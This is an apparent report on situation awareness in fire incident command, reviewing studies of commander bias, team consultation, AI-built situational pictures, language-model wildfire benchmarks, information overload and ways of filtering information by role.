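### Whether bias persists under pressure

Twenty of the firefighters from the tabletop exercise took a second test about a factory fire some weeks later. Edgar and colleagues found almost no relationship between their bias in the two exercises (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But nothing depended on the results, and the firefighters may have been relaxed.

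In *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022) tested 19 British incident commanders during two high-stakes professional assessments about a year apart. One exercise involved a fire at a school and the other a fire at a care centre. Each commander took over a developing incident, while role players acted as police, ambulance staff and journalists. Anyone who failed lost the command role and had to requalify within three months or give up part of their salary and a vehicle. Immediately after each exercise, the commanders judged 24 or 28 statements about it.

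This time, bias was somewhat consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.335 (p = .046). Sallis and colleagues suggest that each person has a "resting bias". They compare it to a pin with a spring attached, because circumstances can pull a person away from it but stress pulls them back. Under stress, the brain has less capacity for careful analysis and relies more on habit.

The commanders' individual scores show that any stable personal bias would have to be weak. Eight people were conservative in both exercises and three were liberal in both, but seven changed direction and one moved to zero. That makes 11 matches among the 18 who leaned one way or the other in both exercises, and chance alone would have produced nearly ten, so a fire service could not safely label a commander "conservative" after one exercise.

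The case for pressure as the cause is weaker still. It depends on comparing one group in tabletop exercises with a different group in assessments. Each group had about 20 people, so the difference between the two correlations could be chance. Sallis also reports that the commanders had discussed their first results with him, apparently before the second assessment. Some may have tried to correct their bias, which would have made it look less consistent. A better test would put the same commanders through easy and stressful exercises without telling them their scores in between.

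Confidence was more stable than bias. People who were confident in one exercise tended to be confident in the next, in both the tabletop tests and the assessments. But confidence did not correlate significantly with actual awareness in any of those four exercises. Sallis and colleagues warn that this mismatch could make commanders hasty or hesitant. Small samples and noisy awareness scores could hide a modest relationship, but if a commander feels equally sure at every incident, that feeling gives little warning when their awareness is poor. A trial of new software should therefore test what commanders know as well as ask them whether the display helped.

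Sallis and colleagues do not report whether awareness or bias was related to the assessors' verdicts, even though two commanders failed the second assessment. That comparison would be directly relevant to the objection that awareness explains errors only after the fact, but two failures are far too few to settle it.

### One pair of eyes or two

One natural way to catch what a commander misses is to add a second commander. Wolbers tested this with 112 Dutch fire commanders from all 25 of the country's safety regions, who averaged nine years in command. Each watched five videos of a simulated fire from the viewpoint of someone walking through the scene.

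The fire starts in the garage of an industrial building that also houses a laundry, a car repair shop and a print shop. It spreads to the laundry, where a hidden ecstasy laboratory explodes, part of the building collapses, and a firefighter goes missing. Blue barrels and chemical equipment are clues to the laboratory. After each video, the commanders judged 15 statements using the QASA method, five for each of Endsley's levels, making 75 in total. One perception statement was that people in front of the print shop were blocking access to the laundry. A comprehension statement was that the changed colour of the smoke meant the laundry fire was getting worse. A projection statement was that heat-damaged chemical containers behind the building could make the fire develop rapidly.

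Wolbers randomly assigned the commanders to three conditions. Forty-four worked alone. Thirty-four worked in pairs but could consult each other only after each video, just before answering. Another 34 worked in pairs and could talk throughout over a video call.

| Condition | Median score, all levels | Median score, comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73.26 | 75.33 |
| Periodic consultation | 69.64 | 76.63 |
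| Continuous consultation | 67.03 | 69.81 |

Commanders who talked throughout scored significantly lower than the other two groups, both overall and on comprehension. Those who worked alone had the highest overall score, and those who consulted periodically did slightly better on comprehension, but Wolbers does not report a significant difference between these two groups. The result is therefore better evidence against constant conversation than against teamwork. Perceived awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, so commanders who talked throughout apparently did not feel worse informed.

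The paper is a preliminary report, and its statistics contain an error. It reports H(2) = 20.92 with p = .004 for the overall comparison, but that H implies a p of about .00003. For comprehension, it reports H(2) = 22.29 with p = .002, but that H implies a p of about .00001. Both printed p-values would be right if each H were ten lower, so a misprint is likely, and the differences are significant either way. A more serious problem is that partners who discuss their answers are not independent of each other. The 34 people in each paired condition formed about 17 pairs, and the paper does not mention adjusting for this, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

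The set-up also favoured working alone. The commanders watched recorded videos at home and could not look for information, whereas a real commander can walk round the building or send someone to check. Both partners saw the same pictures, so neither had much to add, and talking made it harder to watch and listen. At the apartment fire, a second commander could watch the rear of the building while the first stayed at the front.

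Wolbers recommends that a second commander survey the scene alone before finding out what the first commander believes and challenging it. The results fit this advice, but the experiment did not test it, because the partners who consulted periodically had no separate view of the fire to compare.

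## How AI builds a situational picture and how commanders use it

The commanders in Wolbers's study watched the simulated fire on video and judged it for themselves. At a large incident, a commander instead learns most of what is happening from map symbols and log entries, many of which software now produces. Each symbol or entry has gone through several processing steps since the original observation or measurement, and an error at any step can reach the commander looking like a fact.

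### From sensor to screen

At 02:14 in the invented apartment fire, a crew leader in the evacuation group radios, "Woman in 5C, can't use the stairs, might be a kid with her." A minute earlier, a dispatcher took the emergency call from the woman on the fifth floor. The table shows the radio message's path to the commander's screen.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong | What would reveal it |
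|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The system records the speech and the time | The signal drops out, or the log shows when the message arrived and not when the crew leader spoke | The time of the observation and of the last contact with that radio |
| Transcription or detection | Software turns the speech into text | "5C" becomes "5E" | The original audio, with doubtful words highlighted |
| Location | A symbol appears at flat 5C | The symbol appears at the radio's last known position, one floor down | How the software got the position, and how precise it is |
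| Merging | Software links the message to the emergency call | Two women become one, or one becomes two | The list of reports behind the symbol |
| Inference | Software ranks the message as a possible rescue of two people | "Might be a kid" becomes "child present" | A label that separates reports from estimates, with a probability |
| Display or summary | The commander reads that a resident in 5C needs help | The summary adds that a crew is on its way, or the symbol stays up after the rescue | A link from each statement to its source, and the statement's age |

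The marks in the last column concern an item's source, age or confidence. A commander has no time to check them on 400 items an hour, but can check them on the one item a decision depends on.

### Capture, detection and transcription

Some errors start in the sensor, and later steps pass them on. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined public fire datasets before using them in *AI4Fire*, a test of language models on wildfire tasks. One dataset contained 67 aerial images of a burn, each with a recorded maximum temperature of exactly 187.424 °C. Something had cut the readings off at that value, and they could not identify what. Because the dataset's threshold for fire was 200 °C, its labels described all 67 images as smouldering or free of fire, although the collection they came from files them as fire. A drone with the same ceiling would never show the fourth-floor window above 187 °C,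 however hot it became. A display could warn of this by showing "187 °C or more", but only if its designers knew about the ceiling.

With AI smoke cameras, software makes the first detection and a person checks it. *AI joins the wildfire watch across the West* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes a March afternoon when software flagged possible smoke on a camera in an Arizona forest. Analysts confirmed it wasn't cloud or dust, then alerted the state forestry agency and the largest electric utility. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past seven acres. A network of about 1,240 cameras in California works similarly.

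A meteorologist at the Arizona utility says the cameras give notice an average of about 45 minutes before the first emergency call. The advantage is mostly in remote areas, since people in towns report fires quickly. Pano AI, which sells the cameras for about $50,000 each a year, says its technology detected 725 wildfires in the United States last year. That figure doesn't include the fires the cameras missed or the clouds analysts had to rule out. Patrick Roberts, a RAND researcher whom Pineda and Peterson interviewed, says that even after a correct detection, people still have to decide whether and where to send crews and whether to evacuate.

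Radio transcription is harder to check at a glance, because a wrong word can look as plausible as the right one. Watch Duty is a non-profit wildfire app run by active and retired firefighters, dispatchers and other responders. Its volunteer reporters listen to up to 20 radio feeds each and send alerts to the public. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a tool that transcribes about 400 feeds using Gemini, Google's language model, and flags a possible new fire in under 30 seconds. In July 2026, the tool picked up the first dispatch to a night-time fire in Washington state. The reporters verified the fire, then sent the app's first overnight critical alert.

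Google reports that the tool cut the word error rate on poor-quality radio audio from 38% to 22.34%. The standard formula for this rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words actually spoken. At an error rate of 22.34%, the crew leader's 13-word message would contain about three errors. The message would still be understandable if they fell on "the", "a" and "be", but an error in "5C" could send a crew to the wrong door. The formula counts these errors equally, and Google doesn't say how often the tool gets addresses or unit names wrong.

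This error rate may be good enough for Watch Duty, because the transcripts only need to prompt reporters to listen, and the reporters check the fire before alerting anyone. A commander who used the same transcripts as a log of what crews had said would have no reporter to check them first. The figures also come from Google, which staffed the project and had given Watch Duty $2 million.

### Location, age and duplicates

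A correct observation is not much use if it is mapped to the wrong place. The US National Guard, the reserve force that states call on in disasters, built a system called Theia to put aerial video on a map. Smith, in *Guard Employs AI to Battle Wildfires, Improve Disaster Response*, explains that every type of aircraft delivered its footage differently. Theia converts the data attached to each video into a common format, then uses AI to overlay roads, landmarks and other markings. Analysts, who used to draw these overlays by hand, use them to track the fire. Officials also want the information to reach people on the ground.

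The overlay's accuracy depends on the data attached to the video. If the aircraft's recorded position or camera angle is slightly off, the software may draw a road name over the wrong street, and the label will look just as sharp as a correct one. An officer told Smith that the overlays were highly accurate, but the article gives no error figures. Smith also wrote before the system was fully operational, so the article is better evidence of what the Guard wanted than of how Theia performs at a fire.

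Theia's other purpose is to shorten delays. Smith describes reports that pass up through several levels of command and are revised at each one, and by then the fire has moved on. Wildfire crews had a similar problem with maps. In *One Digital Tool Unites 35,000 Firefighters Fighting America's Wildfires*, Schultz writes that mapping staff used to update the map overnight and leave it unchanged until the next shift. If a firefighter didn't get back to the command post by nightfall, their observations were left out of that day's map. New teams also repeated house-by-house surveys because they hadn't received the previous team's results.

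The National Incident Feature Service has replaced that cycle. It is a shared, continuously updated set of map data covering fire edges, control lines and supply points. About 6,700 incidents went into it in 2025. The wider platform has 35,000 users, up from about 300 in 2014. Most are firefighters who enter and read data on a phone or tablet. Incoming crews can look at a fire on the map before they reach it. Agencies are still only testing AI to manage the flow of data, so people build most of this picture. Esri, which makes the platform's software, published Schultz's article on its website, though the article quotes federal fire staff throughout.

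Every five minutes, the service publishes the data that officials have cleared for the public. The published copy is recent, but the fire edge in it may be hours old if nobody has mapped the fire more recently. A display marked "updated 3 minutes ago" could therefore be accurate and still mislead a commander, who needs to know when someone last saw the fire edge. Google and Watch Duty both take data from the public feed, so a commander who finds the same fire edge in both apps may wrongly think that two independent sources confirm it.

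Old record-keeping habits can make a live map inaccurate, as the Austrian platform FireOPS shows. Volunteer firefighters in the district of Perg built it to combine alarms, vehicles, hydrants and weather on one map for commanders. *FireOPS* (Wallner, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) examined the district's dispatch log from a flood in September 2024, which comes from separate record-keeping software. In 373 of the log's 375 vehicle dispatches, the departure time is identical to the dispatch time. These times cannot be right, because volunteers often have to get to the station first, and Wallner and colleagues conclude that the software copied the dispatch time. A map that relied on this field could show engines on the road before their crews had reached the station.

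Arrival times were missing for 30% of the vehicles, because crews had to send a status code from the vehicle and had only recently begun to do so. Another five vehicles were recorded as arriving before they were dispatched. That kind of error is easy to spot, but a commander could read a blank arrival time as "not there yet" when the crew has been working for an hour, unless the display says "arrival unknown".

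FireOPS also combines duplicate alarms into one incident. Each alarm now arrives through both the radio alerting network and a dispatch server that the software checks every ten seconds. If one route fails, the alarm still gets through, which is useful because the server slows down when emergency calls come in from across a region. The developers have not measured how much this helps. Merging two copies of one dispatcher's entry is much easier than deciding whether a radio message and an emergency call concern the same woman. At the apartment fire, it would be safer to show both reports as a possible match until a crew confirms that they concern the same person, because a wrong merge could leave someone behind.

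According to Wallner and colleagues, commanders at the flood found the district-wide map the most useful part of the platform. By May 2026, 132 brigades had installed FireOPS. Wallner and colleagues are open about the gaps in the data, but they develop the platform themselves, and they do not claim that it improved response times.

### What language models add

FireOPS has an AI assistant that isn't yet in routine use. It searches about 27,000 manuals, rescue cards and hazardous-materials sheets, and a language model writes an answer from the passages it finds. During the flood, crews looked up this kind of information on paper or asked for it by radio. Wallner and colleagues have put off testing how often the assistant retrieves the wrong passage or invents an answer, so nobody yet knows whether it would be safer than the paper manual.

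The test by Zhao and colleagues gives some idea of what general-purpose models can do. They ran six core models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,446 items across five wildfire tasks. Each model answered every item twice, once with only the task (the "bare" run) and once with one relevant addition, such as access to a database (the "grounded" run). They also scored a simple rule or detector on each task for comparison.

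| Task and measure | Addition in the grounded run | Simple comparison | Six models, bare | Six models, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about fire records, share correct | A tool for querying the database | 14% (same answer every time) | 0–16% | 88.5–100% |
| Smoke in camera images, share of smoke found | An earlier clear image from the same camera | 92% (detecting any change between images) | 51–64% | 55–74% |
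| Next day's staffing, error (lower is better) | Up to six similar days at earlier fires | 0.146 (repeating today's number) | 0.157–0.193 | 0.170–0.248 |
| Questions about aerial images, share correct | Seven temperature figures | 63% (most common answer) | 53–65% | 54–66% |
| Fire danger, average precision (higher is better) | Monthly climate figures | 0.654 (a temperature rule) | 0.485–0.697 | 0.515–0.682 |

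The database result is the most encouraging for incident command, but the gain came from letting the models look up the answers. Without the tool, they had to answer questions about 2.3 million records from memory, so low scores were to be expected. A commander could use such a tool to ask in plain language which crews have been inside longest. However, the tool can only return what the database contains. If asked when the engines in Perg set off, a model could write a correct query and still give 373 doubtful times.

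In the bare run, the models missed between a third and a half of the smoky images. The simple detector found far more but also raised false alarms on 43% of the clear images. Giving the models an earlier image helped them find more smoke, but the first test of this was flawed. The earlier image was always 44 to 80 minutes older than a smoky one but only 9 to 30 minutes older than a clear one, and the time was printed on each image, so a model could have used the gap as a clue. Zhao and colleagues noticed this, matched the gaps and hid the times, and the earlier image still raised the share of smoke found by about six percentage points across the models.

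None of the six models beat the rule of repeating today's staffing number. Zhao and colleagues divided each error by the fire's average staffing. For a fire that averages 200 people, repeating today's number would be off by about 29, and the best model without similar past fires to refer to would be off by about 31. Even a statistical model trained for the task barely beat the rule, perhaps because staffing changes slowly. Showing the models similar past fires made most of their forecasts worse. Two models mostly applied the typical change from those fires to today's number, which is less accurate than assuming no change. The models were also predicting how many people the next day's report would list, which may differ from how many the fire needed.

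The fire-danger task tested whether the models' stated probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The core models' probabilities were off by an average of 12 to 33 percentage points, compared with about four for a forecast based only on the month. This was partly because a third of the items were fires, far more than in real life, and the instructions didn't include this information. When the instructions included the proportion, the four proprietary models' average error fell to between 2.5 and 15 points. A commander wouldn't know the true proportion either, so a language model's stated probability is a poor measure of confidence until someone has tested it against outcomes.

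These scores are little guide to how well the smoke cameras and other specialised systems already in use perform. Zhao and colleagues tested general models without worked examples or extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. But the test data were public, so some may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised their scores. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the models with human experts or include a building fire, and they state that the scores do not qualify any model for operational use. The practical lesson for a fire service is to compare any product with a simple rule first. For example, a vendor's staffing forecast may look impressive but be no more accurate than using yesterday's number.

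### When the picture is invented

Emergency staff are more likely to already use a language model for writing than for any other task. The environmental news site Grist gave the disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton a flood alert from a New Mexico county, and she had a model built by the company EM1 rewrite it. The original didn't say who had sent it or which area had to evacuate. The new version named the county and left marked blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates. The blanks are useful because they show officials what information is missing.

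Sutton considered the new alert far better, although EM1 used her research to train the model. But it also left out information. The original alert said that the river had breached its banks and that the park was open to recreational vehicles. The new one said only that floodwater was rising, and it mentioned people and pets but not vehicles. An official who checked it for false statements could easily miss these omissions.

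Grist also reports a case that went worse. After Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast in 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama wanted local organisations to take the danger seriously. He asked a chatbot for help and published a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. The graphic was not meteorologically accurate. Grist has the story second-hand from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and heard it from a meteorologist. Grist doesn't report what the graphic got wrong or whether anyone acted on it.

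The usual labels would not have exposed the error. The graphic was recent, and its source was the official responsible for the county. A confidence figure would not have helped if the chatbot had made that up too. Readers needed to know that a chatbot had produced the graphic and which forecast, if any, it had used. Without that, only someone who knew the weather could have spotted the error, and the manager apparently couldn't.

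Rules against AI may make that kind of label less likely, because staff who aren't supposed to use a chatbot have a good reason not to label its output. Most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but the experts Grist interviewed think many staff use it anyway, often through personal accounts. If an agency allowed some uses and required a label, the incident commander would at least have a chance to ask where a map came from.

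### What fire officers ask for

Two small interview studies from the National Fire Academy's programme for senior officers asked American fire service members about AI. Richio (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department*, interviewed 12 members of that department. More than 80% wanted better information on things such as the building's stability, hazards and occupants, and where their own people were. One said the most serious challenge of the job was having to decide with limited information.

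However, more than 80% of them said that a system must present information without distracting or overwhelming its users, and one warned of "too much of a good thing". They also wanted the incident commander to keep the final decision, and many worried that people would come to depend on the software. Their main requests concern the first steps of the sequence. Warning of a collapse or locating a crew requires sensors that work inside a burning building, but it doesn't require a well-written summary.

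Vega (2024), in *Intelligent Response*, interviewed eight senior leaders in large Texas cities whose departments already used AI platforms. They were mostly positive, and one said the system had automated much of resource allocation. They complained about practical problems, including poor connections in remote areas and the future cost of repairs and upgrades. One leader wanted staff to keep checking the AI's predictions, particularly in life-or-death decisions, and another wanted built-in audit trails. An audit trail is a stored version of the source mark that lets an investigator trace what a commander saw and where it came from.

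Neither study can show that AI improved a decision. Richio worked in the department and knew most of the people he interviewed, who were mostly discussing tools they had not used. Some of his percentages may not include everyone, since 82% of 12 is not a whole number. Vega chose departments known for adopting AI, and their leaders had reason to defend the investment. Both studies also predate the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The studies are still useful as a list of requirements, especially where the two groups agree that people should keep making their own assessments.

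### A shared picture and a shared understanding

Giving everyone better information, as the officers want, would not guarantee that they all understood it the same way. For *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking* (2013), Wolbers and Boersma observed ten Dutch exercises in which police, fire, medical and municipal officers met in a field command centre. They contrast treating the common picture as an "information warehouse", from which each service takes the facts it needs, with treating it as a "trading zone", where the services negotiate what the facts mean and what each will do about them.

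In one exercise, a cargo ship leaked toxic gas condensate near a fishing boat full of injured tourists, with ambulance crews already on board. The officers arranged for a fireboat to put up a screen of water against the gas. The fire officer concluded that there was now enough time, but the medical officer concluded that everyone had to leave the boat at once because the screen might stop at any moment. There would be no time for the usual sorting of patients by urgency, and at least 60 casualties would reach the harbour together. Both officers already knew about the screen, so they would have learned nothing new from a symbol on a map.

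In another exercise, a man had opened a gas valve in an apartment building, and the fire officer wanted to clear everything within 500 metres because he was thinking of an explosion he had seen in Amsterdam. The police officer did not have enough people to close off an area with a school, a building site and a railway line. The Amsterdam explosion turned out to have happened on more open ground, whereas here the surrounding buildings would stop much of the debris. In a similar exercise the next day, a police officer with expertise in explosives thought 100 metres was enough. A 500-metre circle covers 25 times the area of a 100-metre one, so the services needed to discuss the reasons for the distance before drawing it on a map.

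The warehouse idea has a fair defence in the gas leak case, where the dispute could be put down to missing facts. If the picture had included the likely range of the debris and the number of police available, there would have been less to negotiate, and AI might well supply such facts faster. This defence fails for the ship, where the officers disagreed about what a known fact meant for their own tasks. Wolbers and Boersma's cases come from exercises and were chosen because they showed negotiation clearly, so they cannot show how often it happens at real incidents. Steen-Tveit and Munkvold (2021), in *From common operational picture to common situational understanding*, make the same distinction between facts and their meaning, based on practitioners' accounts of working together. Steen-Tveit, in *Using a Public Safety Radio Network for Information Negotiation*, notes that existing tools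 mainly convey facts, while responders also need to share interpretations and implications.

An AI summary could make this problem worse. "Water screen in place, boat protected" would be a reasonable one-line summary of the ship exercise, but it would support the fire officer's view and leave out the medical officer's deadline. A more useful entry would include how long the screen could last and who had to finish what before it stopped. Software could prompt for those details, but the officers would have to supply them. Deciding which version each role should see is also an information-gating problem.

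The picture can also leave out a question that nobody has answered. During an exercise about a school shooting, the medical officer asked how old the students were. The police officer did not know, and the field commander answered that they were high school students. The medical officer objected that it mattered greatly whether they were 12 or 17, probably because younger children may need different equipment or hospitals. The field commander moved on to the number of students in the building and asked someone to verify that everyone else had left. Nobody took on the job of finding out their ages. A summary of that meeting could accurately report that 27 students were still inside but omit the medical officer's unanswered question.

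## Information overload and how data is filtered for each role

A message can get lost simply because too many others arrive at the same time. Information overload occurs when a person receives more input, relevant or irrelevant, than they can process before a decision is due. Suppose the commander at the invented apartment fire needs five seconds to read each item, can spare only 20 seconds a minute for reading, and must decide within five minutes whether Division 4 should withdraw. If about 33 items arrive in that time, the commander will read 20 of them, and the item about the hot fourth-floor window could be among the 13 left unread.

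Workload is a broader idea than information overload. It is how much of a person's capacity the whole job takes up, including talking, moving and deciding. A commander with a silent radio and one very hard choice has a heavy workload but no information overload. Stress is the mental and physical response to demand or danger. A firefighter lost in smoke is under great stress but may have far too little information, while a dispatcher in a quiet room can be overloaded and fairly calm. Kern and colleagues list stress and workload separately among the things their simulations measure. The distinction matters when buying software, because a filter reduces input, which may not help a commander whose real difficulty is fear or a hard choice.

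### The calls for water at a Texas apartment fire

On 7 January 2025, three firefighters suffered serious burns while searching a ground-floor flat in a two-storey apartment building in Texas. The investigation report from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), *Senior Captain and Two Firefighters of Ladder Company Burned During Primary Search* (2026), describes the fire minute by minute.

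The commander arrived at 05:33, and eight more units arrived over the next four minutes. The crew of Ladder 46 went into the flat ahead of the hose. Ladder crews in that department usually did this, assuming that a hose with water in it would follow almost immediately. Engine 35's captain was at the door with an empty hose. At 05:36 he radioed his driver to send water, and he radioed twice more at 05:37, but got no reply. He set off towards the engine to speak to the driver, but on the way a civilian grabbed him and started a fight. Meanwhile the fire grew rapidly, flames filled the doorway, and the front door closed with the search crew inside.

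NIOSH gives no reason for the driver's silence. *Strengthening police and fire coordination to keep scenes safe*, by Attwood, Lago and colleagues, says nobody heard the calls because of radio traffic from arriving units. Stephen Ringer, a co-author, also wrote the NIOSH report, so this explanation probably comes from the investigation.

If so, the radio channel was overloaded, whether or not any person was. Fewer or shorter transmissions might have helped the driver hear, but removing items from the commander's screen would not have. Some of the traffic was avoidable. In the same minute as the captain's first call, the commander mistook an arriving hazardous-materials engine for the safety officer, gave it orders meant for the safety officer, and needed a second exchange to correct the mistake.

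The commander also received a message that was apparently wrong. At 05:37 he asked Engine 35 whether there was water on the fire, and Engine 35 answered that there was and that its crew was going in. NIOSH puts the first water at about ten minutes after the emergency call, or around 05:38, and describes crews spraying it as they broke down the door to reach the search team. Even a perfect summary of the radio traffic at 05:37 could therefore have misled the commander into thinking that the fire attack was under way.

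Overload alone does not explain this accident. NIOSH lists six contributing factors, including the fire's behaviour, the late emergency call, and the delay in getting water on the fire. The fight also delayed the water. All three trapped firefighters tried to radio a Mayday, or distress call, but only one got through. He had pressed an emergency button that gave him an open microphone for 15 seconds. Heat had damaged the firefighters' radios, but NIOSH could not tell whether that was why the other two calls failed.

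### Experiments with more information

Marusich et al. (2016) used two simulated command tasks to test whether extra information itself makes people decide worse, which a single fire cannot show. All the information was relevant to the task. In the first task, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory each directed four units around a map of 14 by 14 squares. A hidden target appeared every 15 seconds, and text reports gave its possible location. Each report had a 50% chance of being right, and wrong reports were off by one square up, down, left or right. Participants received one, five or nine reports per target, depending on the round.

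The extra reports were worth having. If one put a target at C7 and another put the same target at C9, it had to be at C8. Even two reports of the same square helped. If all four possible errors are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.125, so the chance that two matching reports are right is:

0.5² / (0.5² + 4 × 0.125²) = 0.25 / 0.3125 = 80%

Yet participants did not capture targets any faster when they had more reports. They may have struggled to combine the reports, since nine in the 16 seconds allowed for each target is about one every two seconds. But waiting for reports also left less time to move. A unit could cross five squares in those 16 seconds, so a participant who acted on the first report and corrected course later might do as well as one who waited for certainty. The result gives commanders a reason to be wary of waiting for one more report before acting, but it doesn't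 prove that the reports confused anyone.

The second experiment comes closer to testing filtering by role. Participants worked in pairs, one moving the units and the other handling intelligence. In some pairs, each person saw only what their role needed, while in others, each could also see the information their partner mainly used. The wider access did not improve performance, and people who had it rated their own situation awareness lower and trusted their partners less. Marusich had suspected that wider access might lower trust, because people who can see their partner's information can second-guess their partner's decisions.

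Those ratings need some caution because Sallis and colleagues found no significant link between how much fire commanders knew and how much they thought they knew. A participant with wider access might have known just as much but become more aware of what they were missing. The safest reading is that the pairs lost no measurable performance when each person saw only their own role's information. They might still have caught more of each other's mistakes with wider access.

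The same experiment tested labels that stated how reliable each source was. Wrong labels, such as "10% accurate" for a source that was 90% accurate, worsened both performance and self-rated awareness. A filter that ranks messages by source could do similar harm if its reliability scores are wrong.

Older studies that Marusich reviews had similar results, though they used simpler tasks. Chewning and Harrell asked people to predict financial distress at a company from four, six or eight indicators. About a third showed signs of overload, leaving some indicators unused and deciding less consistently. Presumably the other two-thirds coped, so one fixed limit on messages is unlikely to suit every commander, though the study did not test people commanding a fire. The evidence that extra information often fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

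### Eight ways to filter information

Reducing the number of items is easier than choosing the right ones to keep. A filter that passed one item in ten at random would leave the commander with 40 items an hour, which would take 200 seconds to read, but nine times out of ten it would drop the item about the hot window. The methods below differ in how they choose what to keep, and most real systems combine several.

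| Method | What it needs | Rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gatekeeper | Reports from several crews | An aide or supervisor passes on what seems important | The gatekeeper is busy, or misjudges what someone else needs |
| Role | A list of roles and what each one needs | Send residents' calls to the evacuation group | A crew changes jobs, or an item matters to an unexpected role |
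| Location | Positions of people and hazards | Show what is near the user or could reach them | A position is wrong, or a hazard takes an unexpected path |
| Threshold exceedance | A measurement and a limit | Send an alert when the measurement passes the limit | Conditions worsen below the limit, or the sensor goes silent |
| Next decision | The choices available and what would change them | Send items that could change the choice | The software assumes the wrong decision |
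| Learned ranking | Past items and how people used them | Show the items with the highest predicted importance | A rare danger resembles items that people used to ignore |
| AI summary | Logs, transcripts and other text | Replace many items with a few sentences | A doubt or an unanswered question disappears |
| On request | A store that people can search | Show an item only when someone asks for it | Nobody knows to ask, or someone asks for too much |

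Human gatekeepers can ask a crew what it meant, which is a large advantage. NIOSH recommends that commanders put a supervisor in charge of each division or group from the start, and that these supervisors report conditions, actions and needs. This fixed format is a simple filter. At the Texas fire, the commander set up groups for fire attack, search, water supply and ventilation almost immediately, but nobody told him about changing conditions as the fire developed. A commander in the command vehicle can't easily tell whether a silent gatekeeper is failing to pass on information or the crew has nothing to report.

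A dispatcher can filter a whole radio channel by asking crews to limit their traffic. In Hawaii, a crew became cut off above a burning stairwell. According to NIOSH's *One Firefighter Dies During Unprotected Search in Nine-Apartment Building* (2025), the crew's officer called a Mayday at 19:55, and at 19:58 the dispatch centre asked all other companies to maintain radio discipline. Three minutes is a long time for a crew cut off by fire. A radio's emergency button avoids this delay because nobody has to decide that the message is urgent.

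Role rules are the easiest for a fire service to inspect, since a chief can read the list and object to it, but they go out of date as soon as crews change tasks. When Engine 46 arrived at the Texas fire, two of its crew took a second hose to the building and the other two connected the engine to a hydrant. Software that treated "Engine 46" as one role would have sent both pairs the same messages.

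A threshold applies to one number, and the choice of number determines what the alarm detects. An alarm set at 200 °C would not go off if a window went from 60 °C to 150 °C in one minute. An alarm set to a rate of temperature rise would detect that change, but it might also go off whenever the drone turned from a cold wall to a warm one.

### Filtering by the next decision

In decision theory, an item of information is strictly relevant to a decision if it could change which option is best. In the earlier example of whether Division 4 stays or withdraws, withdrawing was better at a 20% chance of a breakthrough because its expected loss was 12, compared with 20 for staying.

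Suppose the commander could find out for certain whether the fire will break through. The crews would withdraw if it will (a loss of 20) and stay if it will not (a loss of 0), so the expected loss would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4. The value of the information is the reduction in expected loss, 12 − 4 = 8 points. A heart-rate reading from a rested firefighter outside would be worth nothing, because it would not change the choice.

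Under the rule, a drone reading that raised the chance of a breakthrough from 20% to 60% would also be worth nothing for this decision, because withdrawing was already the better choice. A reading that lowered the chance to 5% would reverse the decision. A program that applied the rule strictly would pass on the reassuring reading and hold back the alarming one, even though the alarming one might matter a great deal to the evacuation group on the stairs. The program would need a list of every decision each role might face. Commanders mostly don't keep such a list, since they tend to recognise a situation and act on it.

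### Learned rankings, summaries and requests

A learned ranking estimates importance without a list, using past behaviour such as which alerts commanders opened and which they dismissed. It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down. But past behaviour is not a reliable record of what mattered. If commanders rarely opened drone alerts because the old drone was unreliable, the ranking will put a good new drone's alerts near the bottom. Fewer people will open them there, which adds more data that makes drone alerts look unimportant.

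Fitting the ranking to one commander may also strengthen that person's habits. Sallis and colleagues found a weak tendency for fire commanders to be consistently cautious about accepting information, or consistently ready to accept it, from one assessed exercise to the next. A ranking trained on a commander who rejects too much information would show that commander even less.

AI summaries save the most reading but are the hardest to check, because the reader sees the summary and not the items it replaced. Requiring the software to use the same headings as a supervisor's report (conditions, actions and needs) offers some protection, because readers are more likely to question a blank under "needs" than to notice the same omission in a smooth paragraph.

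Making information available on request leaves the selecting to someone who is already busy, though it may seem the safest method because it withholds nothing permanently. In an experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, which Marusich describes, participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Those who could request any or all of the extra items offered with the temperature forecast did worse than those who received one fixed item, such as the probability of freezing. Most of those who could choose asked for several kinds, and although many narrowed their requests as they learned which were useful, a commander at an unusual fire has little opportunity to learn this way.

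People can also ask for too little information. The firefighters' leader at Storm King Mountain could have requested a weather report at any time but did not. Providing information on request works better for background facts, such as a building's floor plan, than for unexpected changes.

### A location-and-task filter built for soldiers

Livingston, Ai and colleagues (2011), in *User interface design for military AR applications*, describe one of the more precise filters. It is part of a prototype for soldiers on foot in cities. Augmented reality, the "AR" of the title, draws labels and symbols over the wearer's view of the real world, and in a city these can quickly cover everything worth seeing. Officers whom the designers interviewed also pointed out that a soldier's hands are usually full and the work is highly stressful, both of which are true of a firefighter. The filter has four steps:

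1. *Define an operation zone.* Planners mark the area that matters to the mission, such as a patrol route or a target, and can change it later.
2. *Set the user's focus.* Each user has two ranges. One is how far their weapon reaches, and the other is how far away they want to know about things. They could add a limit in time.
3. *Calculate each object's impact zone.* This is the space that the object could physically affect. The simplest version is a sphere whose radius is the greatest distance at which the object could do damage. The software recalculates it when the object or the user's objective changes.
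4. *Show or hide.* The software shows an object if its impact zone overlaps the operation zone and one more condition holds. Either the object lies within one of the user's two ranges, or its impact zone overlaps the range of awareness. The software repeats this step as the user moves or turns.

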